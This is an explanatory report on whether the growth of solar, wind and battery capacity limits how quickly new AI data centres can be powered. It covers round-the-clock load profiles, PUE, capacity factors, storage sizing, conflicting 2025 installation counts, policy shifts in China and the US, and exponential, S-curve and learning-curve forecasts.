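# Solar and Wind Growth as a Limit on How Fast New AI Computing Can Be Powered

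## What it takes to run AI computers on solar and wind power

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run in data centres, buildings that hold thousands of specialised chips and the equipment that powers and cools them. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, compares the first phase of one data centre that Meta is building, at 1.7 gigawatts (GW), with Seattle's peak electricity demand. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *AI energy use* that AI data centres worldwide could draw about 30 GW at the end of 2025. Solar panels and wind turbines make up most of the generating capacity that the world adds each year. In 2025 builders added more than 600 GW of solar and about 160 GW of wind, according to the International Energy Agency's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026).

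The pace of solar and wind construction would limit how fast new AI computing comes online only if gas turbines, nuclear plants and spare grid capacity were slower to arrive or harder to get. This is plausible, since *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) reports waiting lists of four to seven years for new gas turbines. Total gigawatts of capacity suggest that solar and wind are growing fast enough, but those totals are misleading because a gigawatt of solar panels produces only a fraction of the energy that a gigawatt of computers uses in a year, and produces nothing at night.

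### Why the computers run around the clock

Developers train an AI model by running thousands of chips in parallel on one very large calculation. Using the finished model to answer users' requests is called inference. A large training run can last for months without a break. During that time, according to Newkirk and colleagues, each server draws on average 70–80% of its manufacturer's rated maximum power, and demand stays flat from hour to hour and day to day.

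All the servers in a training run pause and resume together, which makes a site's power use swing sharply. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of the engineering problems, describes sites that drop from nearly full power to an idle level of 20–25% within seconds and recover just as fast. Fast-acting batteries and power electronics have to absorb these swings whatever the source of the electricity. The swings have little effect on how many panels or turbines a site needs.

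Power demand varies more for inference than for training because inference follows users' habits, but how much more is uncertain. *Unlocking AI Data Center Interconnection Capacity* (2026) used simulated profiles in which average demand over a day was 98.7% of that day's peak for training and 92.3% for inference. In Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) assume that training servers use 80% of their computing capability over a year and that inference servers will reach only 20% by 2030, because operators keep enough machines for the busiest moment. The first study's figures describe power and the second's describe computing, and the two differ because an idle server still draws about a fifth of its rated power. Neither set is based on much metered data. This uncertainty matters because Smith and colleagues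 expect inference to use about 80% of AI servers' power by 2030. Assuming perfectly constant demand is a good approximation for a training site and a cautious one for an inference site, because inference peaks during the day, which would suit solar somewhat better.

Owners also have a financial reason to keep chips busy. Newkirk and colleagues value an hour on one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, at its rental price of $2.40. Their model site with 100,000 of these chips needs about 131 megawatts (MW), or 1.3 kilowatts (kW) per chip, including cooling. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, each chip uses about 13 cents of electricity an hour, so an owner who switches one off to save power gives up roughly eighteen times what they save.

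### From the chips to the meter

Less than half of the electricity that enters an AI data centre reaches the AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that other parts inside the servers multiply the chips' power use by 1.53, networking and management equipment multiplies that by 1.14, and cooling and electrical losses multiply it by a further 1.4. The combined factor is 2.44, so a site that draws 1 GW at its peak supplies about 0.41 GW to the chips.

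The last of those factors has a name, power usage effectiveness (PUE):

PUE = power entering the whole facility ÷ power used by the computing equipment

A PUE of 1.0 would mean no cooling and no losses. Smith and colleagues model an average of 1.145 in 2024 for American sites that serve AI, compared with 1.45 for all American data centres. Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Global Data Center Survey 2026*, found an average of 1.52 among operators worldwide, many of whom run older buildings. Epoch AI's 1.4 is higher than 1.145 partly because it describes a site at full power rather than an average over a year. For 1 GW of computing equipment running steadily, a yearly average of 1.145 means the site needs about 10 terawatt-hours a year, and a peak of 1.4 means the supply must be able to reach 1.4 GW.

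Some power is also lost in conversion on its way to the chips. Solar panels and batteries produce direct current (DC), public grids carry alternating current (AC), and chips run on DC. When solar power travels over the grid, an inverter turns it from DC into AC, and the data centre then turns it back.

The phrase "a 1 GW data centre" can thus refer to the computing equipment, the whole facility, or the capacity that the owner has requested from the grid operator. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centres use only about half of their requested capacity on average.

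### Power, energy and capacity

Power is the rate at which a device uses or produces energy, measured in watts. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a heater drawing 1 kilowatt (kW) for one hour uses 1 kilowatt-hour (kWh). A gigawatt (GW) is a million kilowatts, and a terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kilowatt-hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so 1 GW running all year uses 8.76 TWh. An average gigawatt means 8.76 TWh over a year, even if the power varies, so dividing annual terawatt-hours by 8.76 gives average gigawatts. Smith and colleagues estimate that all American data centres used 192 TWh in 2024, or about 22 average GW.

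Nameplate capacity is the most power that a plant can deliver under rated conditions. A solar plant has two such figures: the DC figure is the sum of its panels' ratings, and the AC figure is the most it can send to the grid. Developers usually install more panels than the grid connection can carry, since panels seldom reach their rating. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Utility-Scale Solar, 2025 Edition* (2025) lists the cost of the same American plants as $1.61 per watt of AC capacity or $1.22 per watt of DC capacity, which makes the DC rating about 1.3 times the AC rating. Comparing an AC total with a DC total without converting introduces an error of about that factor.

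Capacity factor links nameplate capacity to energy:

capacity factor = average output ÷ nameplate capacity

Rearranged, it gives the size of plant that a steady load requires:

nameplate capacity needed = average load ÷ capacity factor

### One gigawatt for a year

A site that draws a constant 1 GW uses 8.76 TWh a year. To generate that much, solar plants with a capacity factor of 25% would need a nameplate capacity of 4 GW (1 ÷ 0.25). Good onshore wind farms, with capacity factors of 33–40%, would need 2.5 to 3 GW.

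Real capacity factors vary with location and rating convention. The American figures below come from the US Energy Information Administration's *Table 4.08.B. Capacity Factors for Utility Scale Generators Primarily Using Non-Fossil Fuels*. The global averages come from *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), a study for the International Renewable Energy Agency.

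| Plants | Capacity factor, 2025 | Nameplate capacity for 1 average GW |
|---|---|---|
| Solar, United States | 24.0% | 4.2 GW |
| Solar, global average | 16% | 6.3 GW |
| Wind, United States | 33.8% | 3.0 GW |
| Onshore wind, global average | 36% | 2.8 GW |
| Offshore wind, global average | 41% | 2.4 GW |
| Nuclear, United States | 91.1% | 1.1 GW |

The two solar rows differ partly because of sunshine and probably partly because of how capacity is rated. EIA rates solar plants in AC, and 24% of an AC rating is about 18% of the corresponding DC rating.

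### One gigawatt for a day, and for a December

Generating 8.76 TWh in a year does not guarantee power when the computers need it. Suppose 5 GW (DC) of fixed panels are installed in a sunny place such as Las Vegas, on a day with twelve hours of light. The hourly output in this example is illustrative.

| Time of day | Solar output | Computers use | Battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 pm to 6 am | 0 GWh | 12.0 GWh | supplies 12.0 GWh |
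| 6 am to 7 am | 0.3 GWh | 1.0 GWh | supplies 0.7 GWh |
| 7 am to 5 pm | 25.6 GWh | 10.0 GWh | takes in 15.6 GWh |
| 5 pm to 6 pm | 0.3 GWh | 1.0 GWh | supplies 0.7 GWh |
| Whole day | 26.2 GWh | 24.0 GWh | takes in 15.6, supplies 13.4 GWh |

During the day the panels produce more than the computers use, but without a battery they would serve only 10.6 of the 24 GWh, or 44%, and the midday surplus of 15.6 GWh would be wasted. A battery that returns 90% of the energy put into it would supply 14.0 GWh from that surplus, just enough for the evening, night and early morning. *Solar electricity every hour of every day is here* (2025), by the energy research group Ember, gives a slightly larger battery size for an average Las Vegas day, 17 kWh for each steady kilowatt, with 5 kW of panels. The extra capacity helps on winter nights, which last about fifteen hours in the middle latitudes. It also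 helps because operators do not normally charge and discharge batteries completely.

Clouds are harder to deal with than nights, Ember explained in an article for Carbon Brief, because every day has daylight but some days have very little sun. In Ember's model, 6 GW of panels and 17 GWh of batteries supply 97% of a constant 1 GW in Las Vegas, 99% in Muscat and 62% in cloudier Birmingham. The missing 3% in Las Vegas equals about 260 hours of full load a year. Masdar, Abu Dhabi's renewable energy company, is using similar proportions for a plant meant to deliver 1 GW day and night. Construction began in October 2025 on its 5.2 GW of solar and 19 GWh of batteries.

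Seasonal variation makes the problem larger still. According to EIA, the capacity factor of American solar plants in 2025 ranged from 13.1% in December to 31.9% in June and July. The 4 GW of solar that balances a 1 GW load over the year would have averaged about 0.5 GW in December and 1.3 GW in June. Covering the December shortfall of about 350 GWh would take about twenty 17 GWh batteries, all full on December 1. Alternatively, the owner could build 7.6 GW of solar, enough to average 1 GW in December. Those panels would average 2.4 GW in June, and the owner would have to sell more than half of that output or curtail it (switch it off).

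Wind helps because it tends to be strongest when solar is weak. American wind plants ran at 43.1% of capacity in March 2025 and 23.1% in September. If 2 GW of solar and 1.5 GW of wind had performed like the national fleets that year, their combined monthly average would have ranged from 0.85 GW in December to 1.16 GW in April. But monthly averages hide calm, dark days, and output at a single site varies more than the combined output of plants spread over a continent. Solar and wind together still don't provide firm supply, meaning power that a user can count on at any hour in any weather.

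### Rates of growth

Solar capacity and AI's demand are both growing, and the usual way to compare them is the compound growth rate. It is the constant yearly percentage that would carry a quantity from its first value to its last over *n* years:

growth rate = (last value ÷ first value)^(1/*n*) − 1

The doubling time follows from it:

doubling time = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + growth rate)

Smith and colleagues expect American data centres to need 148 GW of grid connections in 2030, and their method implies about 44 GW in 2024. That is growth of 22% a year ((148 ÷ 44)^(1/6) − 1), or a doubling every three and a half years. By Epoch AI's count, the power capacity of the largest single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which is a 2.3-fold increase each year (2^(12/10)). That period is too short for the rate to be a good guide to the next decade.

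Total capacity can keep rising while annual additions fall, as long as builders add more than owners retire. A country with 100 GW that adds 20, then 18, then 16 GW ends with 154 GW, although it builds less each year and its growth rate drops from 20% to under 12%. Similarly, *Solar Market Insight Report 2025 Year in Review*, from the US solar industry's trade association, SEIA, records a 16% fall in US additions of large solar plants in 2025, to 34.7 GW (DC), while the country's total solar capacity reached 279 GW (DC). Additions matter more than the total for a new data centre, because existing customers already use the output of existing plants. At the national capacity factor, 34.7 GW (DC) of solar produces about 6 GW on average.

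### Three tests and three ways to supply a site

A solar and wind supply for AI has to meet three requirements. It must produce enough energy over a year, which for a constant 1 GW load means 8.76 TWh plus storage losses. The plants and any grid connection must be working when the chips arrive. The supply must also provide enough power at every hour, including on a windless December night. Meeting one requirement doesn't ensure that the others are met. For example, the 4 GW solar plant produces enough energy over a year but too little power every evening.

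Who has to pass the tests depends on how the site gets its electricity. Many data centres take power from the public grid, and their owners sign power purchase agreements, which are long-term contracts to buy the output of particular solar or wind plants. The plant may be hundreds of kilometres away, and often none of its power physically reaches the buyer. The output bought over a year can equal the site's annual use, but at midnight the computers still run on whatever plants are operating, so the grid as a whole has to meet the hourly test. New power plants and large users also have to wait in an interconnection queue for approval to connect to the grid, and Newkirk and colleagues put the wait at more than five years in some regions.

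A developer can instead build solar, wind and batteries beside the site and keep a grid connection. The site uses the local power first and draws the rest from the grid. This reduces the energy the grid must deliver, and Ember calculates that batteries allow up to five times as much solar capacity behind the same connection. The connection can be smaller only if local batteries, backup generators or a cut in computing can cover the hours when grid supply is tightest. Otherwise the site needs as much grid power on a dark winter evening as it would without solar panels.

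An off-grid site relies wholly on its own generation and storage, so it avoids the queue, but its developer has to pass all three tests alone. The developer can choose how strictly to apply the hourly test. Newkirk and colleagues require their off-grid systems to meet the full load in at least 99% of hours, so some computers may have to stop for up to 88 hours a year. A developer who cannot accept that can add gas generators for the worst weeks or run on gas throughout. According to Ostrovsky, most AI companies that have built their own supply have done the latter so far.

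## How fast solar and wind have grown

Builders around the world installed about 51 GW of solar panels in 2015. Estimates for 2025 range from 500 to 700 GW, and installations will probably fall in 2026. Wind has grown more slowly, although 2025 was a record year for it too.

### Solar since 2015

One of the longest consistent records comes from the Photovoltaic Power Systems Programme (PVPS), a research network under the International Energy Agency (IEA). The annual additions below are from IEA PVPS's *Snapshot of Global PV Markets 2026* (2026), and the totals are from slides by its lead author, de l'Epine (2026), *14th Snapshot of Global PV Markets*. Both are in DC and, for recent years, use the upper end of the programme's estimates.

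| Year | Solar added (GW) | Growth in additions | Total at year end (GW) | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 51 | 28% | 231 | 28% |
| 2016 | 77 | 51% | 308 | 33% |
| 2017 | 103 | 34% | 411 | 33% |
| 2018 | 109 | 6% | 520 | 27% |
| 2019 | 114 | 5% | 634 | 22% |
| 2020 | 146 | 28% | 780 | 23% |
| 2021 | 173 | 18% | 953 | 22% |
| 2022 | 242 | 40% | 1,202 | 26% |
| 2023 | 465 | 92% | 1,674 | 39% |
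| 2024 | 602 | 29% | 2,276 | 36% |
| 2025 | 698 | 16% | 2,974 | 31% |

Over the ten years, additions grew by 30% a year on average, and the total doubled about every 2.7 years. Additions hardly rose in 2018 and 2019, then nearly doubled in 2023, and their growth has slowed since. SolarPower Europe's *Global Solar Market Outlook 2026-2030* (2026), from the European industry association, has lower totals but the same pattern, with additions growing by 85% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025.

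### Why output still grew by 30%

Growth in solar generation has not slowed in the same way. Generation rose by 479 TWh in 2024 and by 636 TWh in 2025, when it reached 2,778 TWh, according to Ember figures in PV Tech's *Record-breaking solar generation in 2025 points to ‘structural changes’* (2026). The 2025 growth rate of 30% was the fastest in eight years. That year's increase equals about 73 average GW and covered three-quarters of the growth in the world's electricity demand.

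The 12% is growth in annual additions, whereas output follows the total capacity in service, which grew by 31% in 2025 (698 ÷ 2,276). If builders kept installing 698 GW every year, the total would still grow by 23% in 2026 and 19% in 2027. A slowdown in construction therefore slows the growth of output gradually, over several years.

Timing also helped solar output grow in 2025, because panels installed in late 2024 ran for their first full year and Chinese developers finished most of their 2025 projects before June, in time for the summer sun. The IEA expects solar output to rise by about another 600 TWh in 2026 even though construction is falling, according to a TaiyangNews (2026) report on the agency's mid-year update. That would be growth of about 22% on a base of 2,778 TWh.

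The world's solar panels produced 2,778 TWh in 2025, an average of 317 GW. About 2,600 GW of panels were in place on average during the year, so their capacity factor was about 12%, based on their DC rating. This is lower than the global average of 16% that Dardour and colleagues found for the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), probably because the fleet includes many rooftop panels and because some of the panels in the upper estimate may not have been running yet. At 12%, producing an average of 1 GW takes about 8 GW of panels.

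### Wind's slower path

Wind generated more electricity than solar for most of the decade. Wind and solar together supplied 4% of the world's electricity in 2015 and 15% in 2024, according to IEA figures in Carbon Brief (2025). Ember's data show that solar output grew tenfold in ten years, which implies that solar supplied about 1% in 2015 and wind about 3%. In 2024, wind generated 2,499 TWh (8%) and solar 2,106 TWh (7%), according to IRENA's *Renewable energy highlights* (2026). Wind output grew by 8.5% that year, less than a third of solar's rate. According to Ember, solar overtook wind in 2025, while the IEA expects this to happen in 2026.

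Annual additions of wind capacity were stable in 2024. They rose nearly 40% in 2025, to about 160 GW, according to the IEA. IRENA reports similar additions of 113 GW in 2024, as cited in Energy Intelligence's *Global Renewables Capacity*, and 159 GW in 2025, which brought total wind capacity to 1,291 GW. Most of the increase came from China, which added 117 GW, 48% more than the year before. All other countries together added little more than 40 GW. The European Union added about 13 GW onshore and 1 GW offshore, and India doubled its additions to 6 GW.

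The IEA attributes solar's lead to low costs, faster permitting and broader public acceptance, according to PV Tech's *Solar PV to drive 80% of global renewables growth by 2030*. RTÉ reported that the IEA cut its outlook for offshore wind by about a quarter in a single year because of policy changes, supply bottlenecks and higher costs.

Capacity figures understate wind's importance. IRENA's 2024 figures imply that the world's wind turbines ran at about 27% of nameplate capacity. At that rate, the turbines added in 2025 will produce an average of a little over 40 GW. That is more than half of the increase in solar output that year, from about a quarter as much new capacity.

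### Why the totals for 2025 disagree

IRENA's *Renewable capacity highlights* (2026) put new solar in 2025 at 511 GW, and IRENA raised the figure to 514 GW in July. The IEA counted 605 GW, Ember 647 GW, and SolarPower Europe 664 GW. BloombergNEF, a research firm, estimated 655 GW shortly before the year ended. A breakdown by country explains most of the differences. The IEA's country figures come from pv magazine USA's *Solar PV led world energy demand growth in 2025* (2026), and the row for other countries is the remainder.

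| Solar added in 2025 (GW) | IRENA | IEA | SolarPower Europe | IEA PVPS, upper estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 315 | 368 | 382 | 415 |
| India | 37 | 48 | 46 | 56 |
| United States | 34 | 43 | 43 | 43 |
| All other countries | 125 | 146 | 193 | 184 |
| World | 511 | 605 | 664 | 698 |

IRENA's figures for the three largest national markets are in AC, and the others are in DC. PV Tech's *Global solar PV installations reached 647GW in 2025* gives Ember's figures for China and India in both. China added 378 GW (DC) or 315 GW (AC), and India added 49 GW (DC) or 37.7 GW (AC). The three largest markets account for 73 GW of the 94 GW difference between IRENA's and the IEA's figures. S&P Global, a research firm, also uses AC and estimated just over 500 GW for 2025, according to TaiyangNews' *Global Solar PV Installations Set For 1st Annual Decline In 2026* (2025).

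Most of the remaining difference comes from coverage. The IEA and SolarPower Europe nearly agree on the three big markets, but SolarPower Europe counts 47 GW more in the rest of the world, even though it leaves out systems with no grid connection. Many households and businesses install panels that no official register records, especially where the grid is unreliable. Analysts then have to estimate installations from trade data, which include some panels still in warehouses at the end of the year.

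Of the 698 GW in the IEA PVPS total, de l'Epine classes 535 GW as confirmed, 73 GW as estimated and 90 GW as an expert guess. About 65 GW of that guess comes from converting the AC ratings of large plants to DC, mostly in China, where it isn't always clear whether official figures are AC or DC.

The sources agree much better on growth. Additions in 2025 rose by 13% according to IRENA, 11% according to Ember, 12% according to the IEA and SolarPower Europe, and 16% according to IEA PVPS. Any one series is therefore a fair guide to the trend, but mixing two of them can create or hide a year's growth. Wind additions grew by about 40% in 2025. IRENA gives their growth as 14%, which is actually the growth in total wind capacity.

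### China's auctions and the fall in 2026

In its annual outlook, the IEA expects the world to add 733 GW of renewable capacity in 2026, 11% less than in 2025 but still the second-highest total on record (Kizhakedath, 2026, *China Renewable Energy Market Forecast Cut by 13 Percent*). Most of the drop comes from China, where solar additions in the first nine months of 2026 were almost 55% lower than a year earlier.

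The cause was a change in how China pays for solar power. New solar plants finished by the end of May 2025 received a fixed tariff, a guaranteed price for each kilowatt-hour. Plants finished later have to compete in auctions and sell their output on the power market, where returns are lower and harder to predict, so developers hurried to finish before the deadline. In the first five months of 2025 they completed nearly 200 GW of solar and 47 GW of wind, according to S&P Global (2025). Ember, which measures solar capacity in DC, counted 111 GW of solar connected in May alone, about as much as the whole world installed in 2018.

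The 55% fall is measured against that rush, so it exaggerates the change in the underlying pace. China had added about 252 GW (AC) by the end of October 2025, which implies about 11 GW a month once the rush was over. A 55% fall from the first nine months of 2025 works out to 10 to 13 GW a month in 2026, so construction has stayed near its pace after the deadline. The full-year fall will probably be smaller than 55%, because the comparison with the rush ends in the spring and developers tend to finish many projects in the last weeks of a year. China added about 63 GW in November and December 2025. China's solar industry association forecast 180 to 240 GW (AC) for 2026, compared with 315 GW in 2025.

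SolarPower Europe expects countries other than China to install about 40 GW more solar in 2026 than in 2025. That is not enough to offset the decline in China, so it expects global installations to fall for the first time in more than 20 years. GlobalData, an analytics firm, calls it the first drop since 2018, according to pv magazine's *Global solar installations face first annual decline in eight years* (2026). The IEA PVPS series shows a small rise in 2018, so in a flat year, whether the market appears to have grown can depend on which count is used.

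In China, wind construction sped up in the second half of 2025 while solar slowed. Developers of very large wind and solar bases there work outside the auction scheme.

### Idle factories

A shortage of panels did not cause the fall. IEA PVPS estimates that the world would have to install about 1,000 GW a year to keep existing panel factories busy, and in 2025 it installed at most 700 GW. The other 300 GW of panels would generate about 36 GW on average at the fleet's capacity factor of 12%.

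Too many factories competing for too few orders pushed Chinese panel prices down by more than 60% from their level in early 2023. The combined net losses of China's major producers rose from about $4.4 billion in 2024 to almost $5.5 billion in 2025, according to IEA figures in pv magazine's *Over 90% of China's solar supply chain is reporting losses, says IEA* (2026). Panel prices have since risen by 10–30%, but more than 90% of these companies still report losses. The Spanish news agency EFE (2026), citing the same IEA study, reported that over 70 companies have declared bankruptcy since 2024. Spare capacity may therefore shrink before it is needed, and buyers could face higher prices if orders surge later.

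Solar growth also faces obstacles that cheap panels don't remove. IEA PVPS finds that in a growing number of countries the main difficulties are now permits, grid connections, congested lines, and the risk that a plant will have to switch off or sell at negative prices. De l'Epine doubts that the world can install 1,000 GW of solar a year until markets in Africa and Latin America develop.

### The fuel shock of 2026

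The Iran war began at the end of February 2026 and disrupted fuel shipments through the Strait of Hormuz. Higher fuel prices gave importing countries a new reason to buy solar panels. The IEA says energy security is now the main force behind renewable construction and is speeding up work in India, Southeast Asia, Africa and the Middle East (WAM, *New IEA forecast sees renewable capacity increase in emerging and developing economies*, 2026). Chinese exports of solar products reached a record 68 GW in March 2026, equal to Spain's entire solar capacity. AP (2026) reported that one Thai solar company was fully booked with rooftop work around Bangkok through February and that Philippine imports of Chinese solar products had roughly tripled in a year.

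So far, this evidence is mostly orders and shipments, which come before installation and sometimes end in storage. The shock has not offset China's fall in 2026. It has also led several Asian and European countries to burn more coal, because gas became expensive.

### What installation figures can show

All these series record what people bought under each year's prices and policies. They show that manufacturers and builders can supply at least 600 GW of solar and 160 GW of wind in one year, but not how much more they could supply. In May 2025, Chinese builders connected panels at a rate that would exceed 1,300 GW over a full year. They could not have kept that up, since they were finishing projects prepared over months, but the episode shows that the price on offer determined how much they built more than any shortage of panels or workers did. The near-doubling in 2023 also could not have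 been predicted from growth in 2018 and 2019.

Policy can also reduce how much is built. China's 2030 target requires about 190 GW of new wind and solar a year, less than half of what it built in 2025, although the IEA expects it to beat the target comfortably.

The world total is also a poor guide to what a particular buyer can get. In 2025, China accounted for 57–61% of solar additions and three-quarters of wind additions. A data centre in Ohio cannot use power from a plant in Inner Mongolia, and trade rules may prevent its developer from buying the same panels.

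### The United States

Solar and wind growth has been weaker in the United States than worldwide. Solar additions of all sizes fell by 14% in 2025, to 43.2 GW (DC). Large plants alone added 30.8 GW (AC) in 2024 and 27.2 GW in 2025, according to EIA figures reported by the Emirati news agency WAM (2026). IEA PVPS attributes the drop in solar additions to costlier structural and electrical parts, continuing shortages of electrical components, high interest rates and uncertainty after the change of government. Annual wind additions peaked at more than 14 GW in 2020 and 2021 and had fallen to less than 6 GW by 2025.

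U.S. federal policy turned against wind and solar in 2025. The government began an early phase-out of tax credits for companies that build or run wind and solar plants. New rules denied support to projects that depend on suppliers with ties to China and some other countries. e-mc2.gr's *Global Renewables to Double by 2030 as U.S. Slumps* lists restrictions on wind and solar projects on federal land and a halt to leasing new areas for offshore wind. Because of these measures, the IEA cut its forecast of American renewable growth to 2030 by almost half, and the solar part by almost 40%. The supplier rules also make idle Chinese factories less useful to American builders than to builders elsewhere.

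At the start of 2026, developers told the EIA that they planned to add 86 GW of large power plants and batteries during the year. They added 53 GW in 2025, which was the most since 2002.

| Large US projects | Added in 2025 (GW) | Planned for 2026 (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| Solar (AC) | 27.2 | 43.4 |
| Batteries | 15 | 24 |
| Wind | under 6 | 11.8 |
| Natural gas | – | 6.3 |

If developers finished all the planned solar and wind, the new plants would produce about 14 average GW at 2025's national capacity factors. American data centres of all kinds used about 22 average GW in 2024.

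The 2026 column shows plans, which can slip. Its wind figure includes two offshore projects that have already been delayed, Vineyard Wind 1 and Revolution Wind, which total 1.5 GW. The end of the tax credits also gives developers a reason to finish early, as the tariff deadline did in China, so some of the 43.4 GW may be projects that would otherwise have been finished in later years.

### Grid batteries

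Battery storage is growing faster than solar or wind. The world added about 110 GW in 2025, more than the gas-fired capacity it has added in any single year, according to the IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources*. Ember, which measures batteries by the energy they hold, counted 250 GWh of additions, up 46% in a year. It also found that the price of battery packs for stationary storage fell 45%, to $70 per kilowatt-hour. In the United States, developers have built more than 40 GW of storage in five years, and more than half of the battery capacity planned for 2026 is in Texas.

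With 250 GWh of storage and 110 GW of power, the new batteries can run at full power for a little over two hours on average. That suits a grid that needs extra power in the early evening, but it would not power a data centre through the night. Ember estimates that the batteries added in 2025 could move 14% of that year's new solar output to other times of day. In Chile and Australia the share was over 50%.

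The batteries added worldwide in 2025 would be enough for about 15 GW of constant load if they were used for nothing else. This assumes Ember's ratio for Las Vegas, about 17 GWh of batteries per gigawatt of constant load. New solar output that year averaged 73 GW.

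## Growth models, their limits and their forecasting record

Analysts forecast solar and wind capacity by extending past construction with a growth model, usually exponential growth, a learning curve or an S-curve. All three fit the solar record to date fairly well, but their forecasts for 2035 differ by tens of thousands of gigawatts.

### Exponential growth and S-curves

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage every year:

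N(t) = N₀ × e^(r × t)

N₀ is the starting value, t is the number of years, and r is the growth rate. Exponential growth describes a young technology well, because the technology is still so small relative to its market that market size does not limit it. But exponential growth eventually passes any limit. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) calculate in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* that at current exponential rates solar and wind would supply all of the world's useful energy by around 2036, so their growth has to slow before then.

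An S-curve adds a ceiling. Its most common form is the logistic curve, which *Electricity in international comparison* (2025) uses to describe how innovations spread:

dN/dt = r × N × (1 − N/K)

K is the ceiling, for example the largest solar capacity the world will ever want. While N is small, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. As N approaches K, growth falls toward zero. Annual additions peak at r × K ÷ 4, when N is half of K.

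The Gompertz curve is another S-curve, N(t) = K × e^(−b × e^(−c × t)), where b and c are constants. Its percentage growth slows from the start, and its annual additions peak earlier, at 37% of the ceiling.

The ceiling has little effect on the early part of a logistic curve, so it is hard to estimate from early data. The table shows the consequences for solar. Each curve passes exactly through the IEA PVPS totals for 2015 (231 GW) and 2025 (2,974 GW), and the row for constant additions repeats 2025's 698 GW every year.

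| Model | 2020 (GW) | 2030 (GW) | 2035 (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, 29% a year | 829 | 10,700 | 38,300 |
| Logistic, ceiling of 30,000 GW | 852 | 8,800 | 18,300 |
| Logistic, ceiling of 15,000 GW | 878 | 7,400 | 11,900 |
| Gompertz, ceiling of 30,000 GW | 1,050 | 6,100 | 10,000 |
| Constant additions | – | 6,500 | 10,000 |
| Actual | 780 | – | – |

The exponential and logistic curves are within 6% of each other in 2020, a smaller gap than the one between agencies' estimates of how much solar the world built in 2025. By 2035, the highest curve is more than three times the lowest. The Gompertz curve fits worst because solar's percentage growth did not slow steadily over the decade.

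The curves also imply very different building rates. With a ceiling of 15,000 GW, additions peak around 2030 at about 1,000 GW a year, roughly what existing panel factories can make. With a ceiling of 30,000 GW, they peak in 2033 at about 2,000 GW a year. On the exponential path, builders would install 8,600 GW in 2035. At the fleet's capacity factor of 12%, all the installed panels would then generate about 40,000 TWh a year, compared with about 31,000 TWh from all the world's power plants today.

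Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth*, fitted exponential and logistic curves to data up to 2015 and compared the projections for 2023 with the actual figures. The exponential curve projected that solar would supply 12% of the world's electricity, and the logistic curve projected 1.5%. The actual share was 5.3%. For onshore wind, the projections were 13% and 5%, and the actual share was 7%.

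### Learning curves

A learning curve links the cost of a technology to how much of it manufacturers have made. The usual formula, Wright's law, is

cost = c₁ × x^(−b)

where x is cumulative production, c₁ is the cost of the first unit, and b measures how quickly cost falls. Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the percentage fall per doubling, called the learning rate, is 1 − 2^(−b). Baumgärtner and Farmer find that the cost of solar panels and the cost of everything else in a solar plant have both fallen by about 12% a year since 1990. Solar energy production grew by 44% a year over three decades, according to Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*. Together these figures imply that b is about 0.35 and the learning rate a little over 20%.

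Lower costs bring in more buyers, whose orders raise cumulative production and lower costs again. Whether this loop produces exponential growth depends on how strongly buyers respond. If cost is proportional to x^(−b), where x is cumulative production, and yearly sales rise by ε percent when cost falls by 1%, then yearly sales are proportional to x^(b × ε). When b × ε equals 1, sales keep pace with cumulative production and growth is exponential. When it is less than 1, the percentage growth rate falls as the industry gets bigger. With b at 0.35, exponential growth would require a very strong response, with sales rising by about 2.9% for every 1% fall in cost. Subsidies and government targets also raised sales in the past, so the history of solar doesn't show that falling costs alone could have sustained its growth.

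Way and colleagues use Wright's law to forecast costs with a stated margin of error. In simplified form, their model is

change in log(cost) = −b × change in log(x) + random error

The method estimates b and the size of the random errors from each technology's history. Researchers tested it by picking past dates and forecasting costs up to 20 years ahead, using only the data available at each date. Across about 6,000 forecasts for 50 technologies, the actual errors closely matched the predicted ones. For solar, wind and batteries, most later costs fell inside the 95% range. Forecasts for electrolysers, which make hydrogen from water, were less accurate because the historical record is short and erratic.

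These tests feed the amounts actually built into the cost forecast, so they show that Wright's law predicts cost well when the amount built is known. They don't test forecasts of how much will be built, which is what matters for powering data centres.

Another method, a generalised form of Moore's law, assumes that cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, however much builders install. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that the errors of the two methods are highly correlated. They give the same forecast while production grows exponentially, but diverge when that growth slows. If solar additions stayed at 698 GW a year, the world's total solar capacity would take more than four years to double and another eight and a half to double again, compared with 2.7 years per doubling over the past decade. Under Wright's law, cost reductions would slow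 in the same proportion.

The difference is modest for solar. Baumgärtner and Farmer forecast a median cost of about $8 per megawatt-hour (MWh) in 2050 if past yearly declines continue, and $12–15 if cost follows Wright's law and growth slows. Wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year, but foundations, installation and other site costs have not fallen in almost three decades, perhaps because larger turbines are harder to put up. Baumgärtner and Farmer therefore expect wind to cost about $43 per MWh in 2050 and to approach a floor of about $35. Way and colleagues argued in 2022 that no evidence supported cost floors in energy models. The newer data make a floor plausible for wind, but still not for solar.

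All these costs are averages over a plant's whole output. They leave out the batteries or other plants needed to supply computers at night.

### National growth ceilings

Another way to set a limit is to look at how fast countries have expanded solar and wind. Cherp, Vinichenko and colleagues (2021), in *National growth dynamics of wind and solar power*, fitted S-curves to national records. In countries where growth had stopped accelerating, they measured the highest yearly increase as a share of the country's total electricity supply. The typical maximum was 0.8% a year for onshore wind (0.6% to 1.1% for the middle half of countries) and 0.6% for solar (0.4% to 0.9%).

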